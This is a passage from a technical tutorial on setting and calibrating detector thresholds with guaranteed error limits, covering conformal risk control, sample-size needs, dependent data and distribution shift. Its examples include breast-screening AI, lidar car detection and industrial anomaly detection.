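Conformal risk control allows 9 misses, while the exact test allows only 4. A threshold that allows 4 has a true miss rate of about 0.5% on average, half the limit. The exact test's stronger guarantee therefore comes with more false positives. On the bell curves of the screening example, reducing the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the false positive rate from 27% to 36%.

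Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids an even stricter requirement. If the operator tested 1,001 thresholds separately and divided δ equally among them, each would need a p-value below 0.00005, and only thresholds with no misses would pass.

Learn then Test can also handle several thresholds or several limits at once. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues required a system to reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and to leave the right label out of its suggestions for at most 1% of the images it accepted. With δ = 10%, the method broke a limit in about 10% of random splits, which is about the most that δ allows. The system still recognised more than 99% of images from a different dataset as unfamiliar.

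*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to summaries of medical documents, with a limit of 15% for each. Conformal risk control set the threshold for flagging unsupported sentences. Across five datasets, 5.7% to 12.8% of documents still had at least one unsupported sentence that the system did not flag. Learn then Test set two thresholds for finding important information that the summary had left out. The system missed an average of 2.0% to 10.4% of these omissions per document. Bedi and colleagues attribute the wide margin below 15% to this method's stronger guarantee. However, for the three datasets with the longest documents, reviewers had to look at 62% to 72% of all source sentences, so the summary would save them little time.

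A useless detector can also easily meet a limit on one type of error. Patel and Jung's target counts a laser scan with no accepted detections as having no failures, so a detector that rejects nearly everything meets the target. They therefore report the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps.

### How much evidence a limit requires

Even with no failures, a small dataset can't support a strict limit. If the true failure rate is α, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator can rule out a rate above α, with error probability δ, only if this is at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by the negative number ln(1 − α) gives

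n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a limit of α = 1% and δ = 0.05, ln δ / ln(1 − α) is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 cases. For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the operator needs about 3/α cases. Conformal risk control needs only 1/α − 1 cases because its guarantee is weaker.

| Limit | Conformal risk control | Exact test, δ = 0.05 | Exact test, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
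| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

An operator who collects only the minimum number of cases will often fail to certify a good threshold. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 cases is only 22%. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473.

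The same calculation applies to false alarms, with harmless cases in place of dangerous ones. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates that for a factory inspection system tested on 150 images of flawless products, the lowest limit that can be set on the false positive rate with 95% confidence is 1.98%. Even if the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among those images, the confidence that the rate is below 1% is only 78%.

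### When cases depend on each other

The formula requires independent cases. A laser scanner that records ten scans a second produces 299 in about half a minute, but they may all show the same few cars on the same road. If the detector finds a car in one scan, it will probably find it in the next, so the second scan adds little evidence.

A standard approximation from survey statistics estimates the effect of dependence. If the data consist of groups of m cases, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, then n cases provide about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For ten recordings of 30 scans each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 scans provide about as much information as 19 independent scans.

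Patel and Jung ran into this problem with KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used automated driving datasets. When they treated each scan as independent, they could show that some thresholds chosen in clear weather broke preset limits when the detector was used in rain. When they treated each recording as a single unit instead, they could no longer show this, and neither dataset was large enough to show that a threshold met any target limit. They consider the second method correct because scans from the same recording depend on each other.

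Counting recordings preserves the guarantee if the recordings are independent. The operator calculates one loss per recording, such as the average loss over its scans, and uses the number of recordings as n. The same applies to products from one batch or documents about one patient. Grouping sometimes loses little evidence. Bedi and colleagues found that repeat patients accounted for at most 1.2% of documents in their data, and removing them changed the measured failure rates by at most 0.1 percentage points.

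### One-in-a-million limits

When the limit is on failures per hour instead of per case, the rule of three gives the required test time. Showing that a car has less than one collision per million hours takes about three million hours without a collision. Putze and colleagues report that in civil aviation, failure conditions classed as catastrophic must occur less than once per billion hours. Showing this directly would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous operation.

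Engineers can shorten the test by measuring component errors, which are more common, and calculating how often they cause an accident. With the invented figures above, showing at most one miss per 50,000 obstacles would take about 150,000 independent obstacles without a miss, or 3,000 hours of driving at 50 obstacles an hour. But this driving doesn't test the assumption that one miss in 1,000 causes a collision. If the real figure is one in 100, the car can meet its component limit and still have ten times as many collisions as intended.

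Extreme value theory offers another shortcut by extrapolating from the highest scores in the data. For many distributions, the scores above a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + x) ≈ q · (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where q is the share of scores above u, σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail falls. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes q · e^(−x/σ). The operator estimates σ and ξ from the scores above u, then solves for the threshold with the desired false positive rate. It may lie far beyond the highest score so far.

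Suppose that 100 of 10,000 harmless cases score above 4, by 0.5 on average. If the tail is exponential (shape parameter ξ = 0), a threshold of about 8.6 gives a false positive rate of one in a million. If ξ is 0.2 and the average excess is the same, that threshold produces about 25 false alarms per million harmless cases, and keeping the rate to one in a million requires a threshold of about 14.6. With 100 scores above 4, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data often won't distinguish clearly between these two tails.

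The method therefore relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail instead of on millions of cases. It also assumes that extreme scores have the same causes as ordinary high scores. If the highest scores come from a rare sensor fault that never occurred in the calibration data, the fitted curve contains no information about that fault. To limit misses this way, the operator would have to fit the low end of the scores for dangerous cases, and there are usually fewer examples of those.

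### How far the real rate scatters

With small calibration sets, the false positive rate on new data can be far from its target even if conditions haven't changed. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, measured this for a detector of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as the output of a particular model. They used 200 texts without a watermark to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then measured the actual rate on 800 other texts without a watermark. Over 20 random splits, the rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points.

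Chance explains nearly all of this. If p is the false positive rate, sampling n calibration cases and k test cases gives a standard deviation of about √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/k)]. In the watermarking experiment, the standard deviation is 1.72 percentage points. Most of this variation comes from the 200 calibration cases, so a larger test set would barely reduce it.

For a strict limit, the relative scatter from calibration is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures in the calibration data. The scatter is about 32% of the target with 10 expected failures and 10% with 100. To keep a 1% failure rate mostly between 0.9% and 1.1%, the operator needs about 10,000 calibration cases.

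Deng used the exact binomial method with 150 flawless images, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05. The threshold could flag at most 8 of the 150 images, so the expected false positive rate was about 6%. In nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the average rate on new images was between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, six thresholds had rates from 4.8% to 12.3%. The 12.3% rate was measured on 786 test images, so chance in the test set probably does not explain why it exceeded the limit. But the guarantee allows for an occasional bad calibration. If each threshold has a 3% chance of breaking the limit and the six are independent, at least one will do so about 17% of the time.

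The share of defects caught can vary even more. For one of Deng's detectors, the AUROC varied by only about 0.006 across three splits, while the share of small defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. A company that tested the detector on only one split could badly misjudge how many defects it would catch.

### Subgroups and individual cases

A system can meet a limit on its average failure rate and still fail often in a subgroup. If 10% of dangerous cases occur at night and the system misses 8% of those but only 0.22% of the others, its overall miss rate is 1%. Bedi and colleagues state that their guarantees do not apply to particular documents or subgroups.

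An operator who knows which subgroups matter can calibrate a threshold for each, but the evidence requirement then applies to each subgroup separately. At a 1% limit and δ = 0.05, 20 subgroups need at least 299 cases each, or 5,980 in total. Dividing the cases by weather, road type and time of day soon leaves some subgroups with almost no data, and the only threshold that passes in those subgroups flags every case. The system also has to recognise the subgroup before it decides. This is easy for day and night, but a system designed to detect a rare disease may not be able to tell which patients have it.

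The strongest guarantee would limit the failure rate for every individual input. But when inputs are so varied that the same one almost never occurs twice, no useful method can provide this guarantee without further assumptions.

To see why, take any input x, such as one exact camera image, and imagine a world where x is harmless. Now imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny region around x, where every case is dangerous. If a case falls in that region with probability ε, the chance that n calibration cases include any from it is at most nε. Shrinking the region can bring this chance as close to zero as we like. The calibration data are then almost always the same in both worlds, so the method accepts x almost equally often in both.

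In the second world, every acceptance of x is a failure, so to keep the failure rate for x below 1%, the method must accept x less than about 1% of the time. Because it can't distinguish the two worlds, it must accept x just as rarely in the first world, where x is harmless. The same reasoning applies to every other input that practically never repeats, so a method with this guarantee would have to flag almost every input, however good its score is.

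The argument assumes that danger can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. If an operator instead assumes that similar inputs carry similar risks, they can learn about one input from others like it. But the guarantee then holds only if that assumption is true. The assumption is hard to defend for camera images, where an empty road and a road with a distant pedestrian may differ by only a few pixels.

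## What happens to a fixed threshold when conditions change

The guarantees so far cover only new cases that resemble the calibration data. When conditions change, a fixed threshold can have a very different failure rate. Patel and Jung list four changes that can push the failure rate over its limit. The score may separate dangerous from harmless cases less well, dangerous cases may become more common, all scores may shift together, or failures may cluster differently.

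### Four ways a threshold breaks

The screening example, with 100 dangerous cases among 10,000 and a 5% false positive rate, can show all four. Changing one thing at a time while keeping the threshold fixed gives:

| Change | Misses | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 | 495 | 0.98 |
| Dangerous cases score closer to harmless ones | 36 of 100 | 495 | 0.92 |
| Dangerous share rises to 5% | 50 of 500 | 475 | 0.98 |
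| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 39 of 100 | 40 | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 1 of 100 | 2,569 | 0.98 |
| Misses cluster in small clinics | 10 of 100 | 495 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the distance between the centres of the two bell curves shrinks from 2.9 to 2 standard deviations. This is the only change that lowers the AUROC, because the others don't change how dangerous cases rank against harmless ones.

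The fall in all scores is especially misleading. Alarms drop from 585 to about 100 while misses almost quadruple, so an operator who watches only the alarms might conclude that the danger has decreased. If only half of the cases lose a standard deviation, for example because they come from a new sensor, the AUROC of the mixture falls to 0.97 and misses rise to about 25.

For the last row, suppose that ten clinics each had ten dangerous cases and missed one. After a reorganisation, one large hospital has 82 dangerous cases and nine small clinics have two each, and every site still misses one. The total missed is still 10 of 100, but the average miss rate per site has risen from 10% to about 45%. This rise breaks a limit only if the limit applies to an average over sites, recordings or patients, as it often must when cases depend on each other.

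### A threshold from 2016 in the clinics of 2023

In the UK's breast screening programme, two specialists read each woman's X-ray images. A panel settles their disagreements, and women with suspicious images are recalled for further tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Google's mammography AI could replace the second reader.

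The AI first analysed old images of 115,973 women from five screening services. Of all the cancers found within 39 months, the AI missed 46% and the first reader missed 56%. Both rates are high because many of these cancers were found only between screenings or at the next one, three years later. The AI's false positive rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.8% for the first reader.

The team then ran the AI at two London services from November 2023 to February 2024, on 9,266 women. They had chosen a threshold for each service from data from 2016. The AI's output did not affect anyone's care, so its recall rate is the share of women it would have recalled. After about two weeks, this share was far above the first readers' and the team raised the thresholds:

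| Recall rate | Service 1, AI | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, AI | Service 2, first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 2016 data | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues adjusted the thresholds based on recall rate because they could not yet know which women had cancer. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After the adjustment, it was exactly two points above at Service 1 but still 5.3 points above at Service 2.

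The AUROC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. More cancers can't explain the additional recalls either, because screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women (0.8%). Nearly all of the additional recalls would therefore have been false alarms. This pattern looks like the case in the table where all scores rise.

New scanners are one likely cause. In the old data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. Hologic makes both, so checking performance by manufacturer would not have revealed the difference. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of women and to human readers who had become less likely to recall women, which widened the gap without any change in the AI.

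The fall in the AI's recall rate cannot be attributed entirely to the new threshold. The trial tested the two thresholds in different weeks on different women, and cancer was more common in the second period. Recall rates also varied widely from week to week, and the trial lasted about eight weeks.

The unchanged AUROC is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mostly shows that the AI still gave a high rank to the cancers that human readers found. It counts only cancers confirmed within three months, and the AI could not call anyone back for tests, so a cancer that only the AI noticed would usually have counted as a false alarm. For the same reason, nobody knows how many cancers the higher thresholds would have missed.

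### One threshold for three scanners

The conditions can also differ between machines in the same month. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial AI to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three scanner models. The AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. They looked for the threshold with the highest sum of two shares, the cancers caught and the healthy women left alone, first for all scanners together and then for each one:

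| Scanner | Median score | Flagged at a threshold of 23 | Cancers caught at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers caught at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |
| All | 7 | 18.6% | 99 of 115 | – | 12.7% | 101 of 115 |

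The table includes only the cancers that the programme's readers found. With separate thresholds, the AI flagged almost a third fewer women and caught two more of these cancers. Either way, it flagged 10 of 15 other cancers that were diagnosed within a year of screening.

The common threshold flagged too many women on the Siemens and GE scanners and too few on the Philips scanner, where the AI gave low scores to both healthy and sick women. The Philips threshold of 16 partly corrected this but still missed 8 of 33 cancers, a much larger share than on the other two machines. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI had seen too few Philips images in training, since its maker said that most training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They consider withdrawing the AI from some scanners a reasonable option.

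Part of the improvement is built into the method, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. Each scanner's own threshold therefore could not do worse than the common one by the measure they used to choose it. With only 20 or 30 cancers per scanner, new data could give thresholds quite different from 16 and 30. The measure also gives the two shares equal weight, so in a population where about 0.6% of women have cancer, one missed cancer counts as much as roughly 170 false alarms.

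Separate thresholds make scores harder to interpret. A score of 20 is above the threshold on one scanner and far below it on another, so a radiologist who reads images from both may dismiss a finding because its score looks low.

### Moving a threshold between driving conditions

Patel and Jung tested such transfers more formally by choosing a threshold under one condition and using it unchanged under another. Their detector consists of four neural networks that detect cars in the same laser scans. Each detection gets one risk score for how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and another for how uncertain it is that there is a car at all. The system rejects detections above the threshold and passes the rest to the software that plans the vehicle's path.

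The failure rate is the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over scans. Patel and Jung chose each threshold with Learn then Test, at δ = 0.05, and then calculated a confidence interval for the failure rate under the new condition. They judged that the threshold met the limit if the whole interval was within it, and that it broke the limit if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise, they gave no verdict.

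The researchers transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. Each dataset had a separately trained detector, so the transfer between datasets changed the sensor, the place and the detector at once. It served as a comparison for the other two transfers.

When they counted every scan as independent, 168 of 240 tests reached a verdict. At a limit of 1%, the threshold for position and size broke the limit every time it moved from nuScenes to KITTI, in five random divisions of the data. A change of distance broke the limit in some divisions. Rain did so only at looser limits of 5% and 10%, which Patel and Jung had included to see where the test would begin to give verdicts. The main failures came with these changes:

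| Transfer | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% | – |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% | – |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% | Wrong detections cluster in other scans |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% | Scores of correct detections fall by about half |

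AUROC indicated a problem only at far distance. In rain it rose slightly, and the threshold rejected almost the same shares of correct and wrong detections as in clear weather. But there were more wrong detections before the threshold was applied, so their share among all accepted detections rose from 12% to 17%. The average failure rate per scan rose more, from 9% to 17%, because wrong detections also appeared more often in scans with few accepted detections, where a single error has a larger effect on the rate. The rain recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic, so these changes may not be due to the rain.

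The score distinguished correct from wrong detections much better on KITTI than on nuScenes, as measured by AUROC, but its values were lower on KITTI. So at the 10% limit, the threshold from nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A fixed threshold could also fail when conditions became easier. On nuScenes, a threshold chosen for far cars sometimes broke the 1% limit for near cars because the scores had shifted, even though wrong detections were rarer for near cars.

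Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Each correct detection that the system rejects is a real car missing from the data sent to the planning software. Thresholds chosen under the new condition kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason for the loss. Under almost all of the conditions, these scores are too weak for a 1% limit. The detectors were only partly trained, and on nuScenes they found only 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold was applied, so a stronger detector might do much better.

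### Why only five tests reached a verdict

When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of scans, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive. All five were on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and in each one the threshold met that limit.

The datasets hold too few recordings for a 1% limit, which takes at least 299 to choose a threshold, as calculated earlier, and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes dataset had 68 recordings for choosing the threshold and 67 for testing it, with 9 to 12 rainy ones in each group. KITTI had about 20 recordings in each group. A 10% limit takes 29 recordings to choose a threshold and 36 to test it, which nuScenes could meet for distance and clear weather, but not for rain.

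Showing that a threshold breaks a limit can take fewer recordings if they contain many failures, but no test showed this either. The lack of verdicts is therefore not evidence that the thresholds still work when conditions change. When Patel and Jung kept whole recordings together in dividing the data but counted scans as units, the most consistent failures appeared again. The failures did happen in these recordings, but the data can't show with the stated confidence that they would happen on other roads.

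### When recalibration restores the false positive rate

If harmless examples from the new conditions are available, restoring the false positive rate is easy. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector for images that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a classifier. They set its threshold on 5,000 ordinary images for a false positive rate of 5%, then changed other harmless images in ways that had nothing to do with an attack:

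| Harmless change | False positive rate, old threshold | False positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Coarser pixels | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Yun and colleagues set each new threshold at the score that about 5% of harmless images with the same change exceeded. This keeps the rate of false alarms near 5% for any score, even a useless one, as long as later harmless images resemble the new calibration images. The method is practical because it needs no examples of attacks, but without them it cannot show what share of attacks the detector still catches. They do not report that share for the new thresholds in the table.

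In the screening example, 79% of harmless cases would exceed the old threshold if their scores rose by about 2.4 standard deviations. If dangerous scores rose by the same amount, a new threshold would restore both the 5% false positive rate and the 10% miss rate. If dangerous scores did not change, a threshold that restored the 5% false positive rate would miss 88% of dangerous cases.

A related experiment by Yun and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. A threshold calibrated only on cropped images caught 96% of attacks but flagged 22% to 27% of harmless images that were noisy or mirrored. A threshold calibrated on cropped, noisy and mirrored images together caught 88% of attacks and flagged 4% to 6% of harmless images of each kind. The experiment's score requires the unaltered original of each image, so it could not be used in practice.

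An unexpected change increased false positives proportionally more when the threshold was stricter. In a separate test with strong random noise, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate flagged 12.4% of harmless images, about twelve times as many as intended. A threshold set for 10% flagged 22.2%, a little over twice as many as intended.

### What a new threshold can repair

When all scores move by the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount restores the original error rates. In the example where every score falls by one standard deviation, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation returns the errors to the original 10 misses and 495 false alarms.

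A larger share of dangerous cases doesn't change the ROC curve, but the operator may need a different point on it. If the dangerous share rises to 5% and misses must stay at 10 per 10,000 cases, the miss rate has to fall to 2%, which results in about 1,800 false alarms. If the score separates cases less well, as in the second row of the first table, keeping misses at 10 results in about 2,300 false alarms. No threshold can then restore the original numbers of both misses and false alarms. That requires a better score, for example from a model retrained on images from the new scanner.

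If failures cluster in certain groups, the remedy depends on the cause. Small clinics whose scanners produce lower scores can use their own threshold. If their images are too poor to show the danger, a new threshold would only add false alarms.

In the Swiss study, the Siemens and GE scanners appear to need mainly a new threshold, while the Philips scanner probably needs a better model. The laser detector probably also needs a better model at a 1% limit, because even thresholds chosen for the new condition rejected most real cars. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift, but large changes in how scanners produce images may require retraining.

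A fixed threshold sometimes holds up better under the same change when it is applied to a different score. In *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, Islam and Miranskyy (2026) set thresholds for five fault detectors on early data from cloud computing systems and kept them fixed for later data. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100. On one test workload, four neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292 because of false alarms, while Isolation Forest, a much simpler method, scored 47. The neural networks did better on other workloads, so the simpler method is not a general remedy. Islam and Miranskyy did not recalibrate the thresholds on later data, so their results don't show whether new thresholds would have fixed the neural networks' poor scores.

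An operator needs dangerous cases from the new conditions to check whether a new threshold is enough, and these may be slow to arrive. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening to measure the share of cancers caught in one subgroup to within five percentage points. At the rate in their London trial, finding 150 cancers would require screening about 19,000 women, twice as many as the trial included.

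## Correcting a threshold when the kind of change is known

An operator who knows what kind of change has happened can often set a new threshold before many new outcomes arrive. Under covariate shift, the old calibration cases are still correct but come in the wrong proportions, so the operator can reweight them. Under label shift, a short formula converts the old probabilities into new ones. If the system moves between a few recognisable conditions, the operator can set a threshold for each.

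### Covariate shift: weighting the old cases

Suppose a company calibrates the obstacle detector of its delivery robots on 1,000 dangerous cases, 900 by day and 100 at night. It then moves most deliveries to the night, where 91% of the dangerous cases now occur. The likelihood ratio of an input is how many times more common it is under the new conditions than under the old ones. Here it is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1 by day and 0.91/0.10 = 9.1 at night. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma uses a different likelihood ratio, which compares dangerous cases with harmless ones.)

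Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use these ratios as weights in conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to any loss that never increases as the threshold falls. The rule of conformal risk control then becomes: pick the highest threshold t at which

[w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + w] / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α,

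where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i and w is the weight of the new case.

The proof changes in only one step. Without a shift, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, but with a shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight. This follows from comparing any two cases, A and B. The probability that A is new and B is old is the new frequency of A times the old frequency of B. The probability of the reverse is the old frequency of A times the new frequency of B. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the weight of A divided by the weight of B.

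With a limit of 5%, the unweighted rule allows 49 misses among the 1,000 cases. A detector that misses 18 cases by day (2%) and 31 at night (31%) passes, but it would miss about 28% under the new conditions. The weighted rule allows at most four misses among the 100 night cases when the new case is at night, and five when it is by day, so the threshold depends slightly on the new case's weight. If that weight is above about 53, no threshold passes and the system has to flag the case whatever its score, which is sensible because such an input was very rare in the calibration data.

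An operator can usually measure how the inputs as a whole have changed, but not how the dangerous inputs have changed. Under covariate shift, the first measurement is enough, because the ratios for all inputs and the ratios for dangerous inputs differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in the formula.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the threshold depend on fewer cases. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would provide the same information is

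effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the delivery robots, the effective sample size is (900 × 0.1 + 100 × 9.1)² / (900 × 0.1² + 100 × 9.1²) = 1,000,000 / 8,290, or about 121. Almost all the information comes from the 100 night cases. At a 5% limit, the expected number of failures in the calibration data falls from 50 to about 6, so the real failure rate varies by about 41% of its target instead of 14%.

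Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They predicted a range for each noise level and wanted the true value to fall outside it at most 10% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the average failure rate was 9.8% without a shift. When they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, the failure rate rose to 17.8%, and weighting with the true ratios brought it down to 9.2%. The weighted method's failure rate varied more between splits than the rate without a shift. The rate varied almost as much for an unweighted method that used only as many cases as the effective sample size, so the formula explains the extra variation well in this experiment.

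### Stronger guarantees for weighted thresholds

Many operators recalculate a threshold as newly labelled cases come in. If each calculation has a 5% chance of producing a threshold that breaks the limit, the chance that at least one does is higher than 5%. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that, with the usual margins, a threshold recalculated forever will almost surely break the limit infinitely often.

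Their method keeps every threshold in the sequence within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires the observed failure rate to be below the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log log n / n) as the number of cases, n, grows. They prove that no margin that shrinks faster can give this guarantee. With 1,000 cases, a 5% limit and δ = 0.05, the margin is at least 1.9 percentage points, so the observed failure rate must be about 3.1% or less.

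The method also works under a distribution shift with known weights, but the margin is much larger. If the average weight is 1, it is at least

1.44 × √ln(π²/6δ) / √(effective sample size),

where π is the number 3.14…, not the dangerous share. For the delivery robots it is about 25 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 5% limit. The company would need about 24,000 calibration cases with the same mix of weights for the margin to fall to 5 points, and even then it could allow no misses. The smaller effective sample size makes the margin about 2.9 times as large. The remaining factor of 4.6 comes from a cruder bound, which takes no advantage of failures being rare. A better bound might therefore recover much of the loss. How to handle wrong weights is still an open question, according to Hultberg and colleagues.

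Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study losses that can rise as the system becomes more cautious. They show that, with n independent cases and m candidate thresholds, conformal risk control exceeds its limit by at most about √(ln(2m)/2n) on average. With 100 candidates and 10,000 cases, their exact bound is 1.8 percentage points. An operator can subtract this amount from the limit in advance if the most cautious candidate meets the lowered limit.

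The experiment used an object detector for ordinary photographs, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 candidates and a limit of 0.33 on a loss that combines missed objects with a penalty for too many detections. Ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the limit in about 48% of random splits, and the adjusted method did so in about 1%. But the experiment does not appear to meet the condition for the exact guarantee, because the loss at the fallback threshold was about 0.32, above the lowered limit of about 0.29.

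Under a known shift, their bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. For the delivery robots, with 100 candidates, the bound is about 51 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 105,000 cases. It is worse than Hultberg and colleagues' bound partly because it treats every case as if it could have the largest weight. Both papers evaluate their shift guarantees with known weights, which an operator rarely has.

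### Estimated weights and unseen inputs

To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues mix old and new inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart, which requires no outcomes. If the classifier gives an input probability q of being new, the input's weight is q/(1 − q), up to a common factor. In the wing experiment, the average failure rate was 9.0% with each of two kinds of classifier. This test was easy because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes. With camera images, the classifier would have to compare distributions over thousands of variables.

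Sometimes the operator can avoid this. If the only change is in the mix of groups defined by one simple variable, such as day and night, and the inputs within each group look the same as before, the weights depend only on that variable. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a hospital that won't share which patients have a sensitive characteristic but will share the percentage who do. That percentage can be enough to calculate the weights.

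Errors in the weights have a limited effect if no weight is far too small. If no true weight is more than k times its estimate, the true failure rate is at most k times the estimated one. Suppose the delivery company believes 70% of its dangerous cases now occur at night, but the real figure is 91%. Its night weight is 7 instead of 9.1, so k is 1.3, and a threshold with an estimated miss rate of 5% has a true miss rate of at most 6.5%.

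There is no such protection for inputs that never occurred in the calibration data. If the robots start working in snow and no calibration case contains snow, no weighting of the old cases can show how often the detector misses obstacles there. The correct weight for snow is infinite, so the system should flag every such case, but an estimated weight may be finite. In about 2% of cases, one classifier in the wing experiment was certain that an input was new, and Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. The largest possible weight is then 99. If the old and new samples are equally large and the limit is 5%, that weight still forces a flag with 1,000 calibration cases but not with 2,000. A larger calibration set could then make the system accept snow scenes even though the set contains no information about snow.

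### Label shift: correcting the odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is dangerous are

[p(x | dangerous) / p(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of dangerous cases. Label shift leaves the first factor unchanged. If the share changes to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

In the screening example, suppose the dangerous share falls from 1% to 0.1%. This multiplies every case's odds of being dangerous by (1/999)/(1/99), or about 0.099. A case with an old probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, now has a true probability of only about 1.1%. If the relative harm of misses and false alarms implies a threshold of 0.10, the operator needs to find the old probability that now corresponds to 0.10. Its odds are (1/9)/0.099 = 1.12, so the threshold on the old probabilities rises to about 0.53.

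In the bell-curve example, keeping the old threshold would produce an average of 2.6 misses and 112 false alarms per 10,000 cases, while the new one would produce 5.6 misses and 11 false alarms. If a miss counts as nine false alarms, the weighted total falls from roughly 135 to 61.

But the miss rate has risen from 26% to 56%. An operator with a limit on the miss rate should leave the threshold alone. Under label shift, new dangerous cases look like the old ones, so if the operator chose the threshold using only dangerous cases, the guarantee still holds whatever share of cases is dangerous. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, recommend this approach of calibrating each class separately when every class has enough cases. It gives an exact guarantee without weights.

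### Estimating the new share without outcomes

The odds correction requires the new share of dangerous cases. The method of Lipton and colleagues finds it from the share of cases that the system flags. If m is the miss rate and f the false positive rate on the old data, then

flagged share = π′(1 − m) + (1 − π′)f, so π′ = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the screening example with m = 10% and f = 5%, a rise from 585 to 925 alarms per 10,000 gives π′ = (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5%. With more than two classes, the same calculation inverts a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns cases of each true class to each possible class. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the model has to flag dangerous and harmless cases at different rates.

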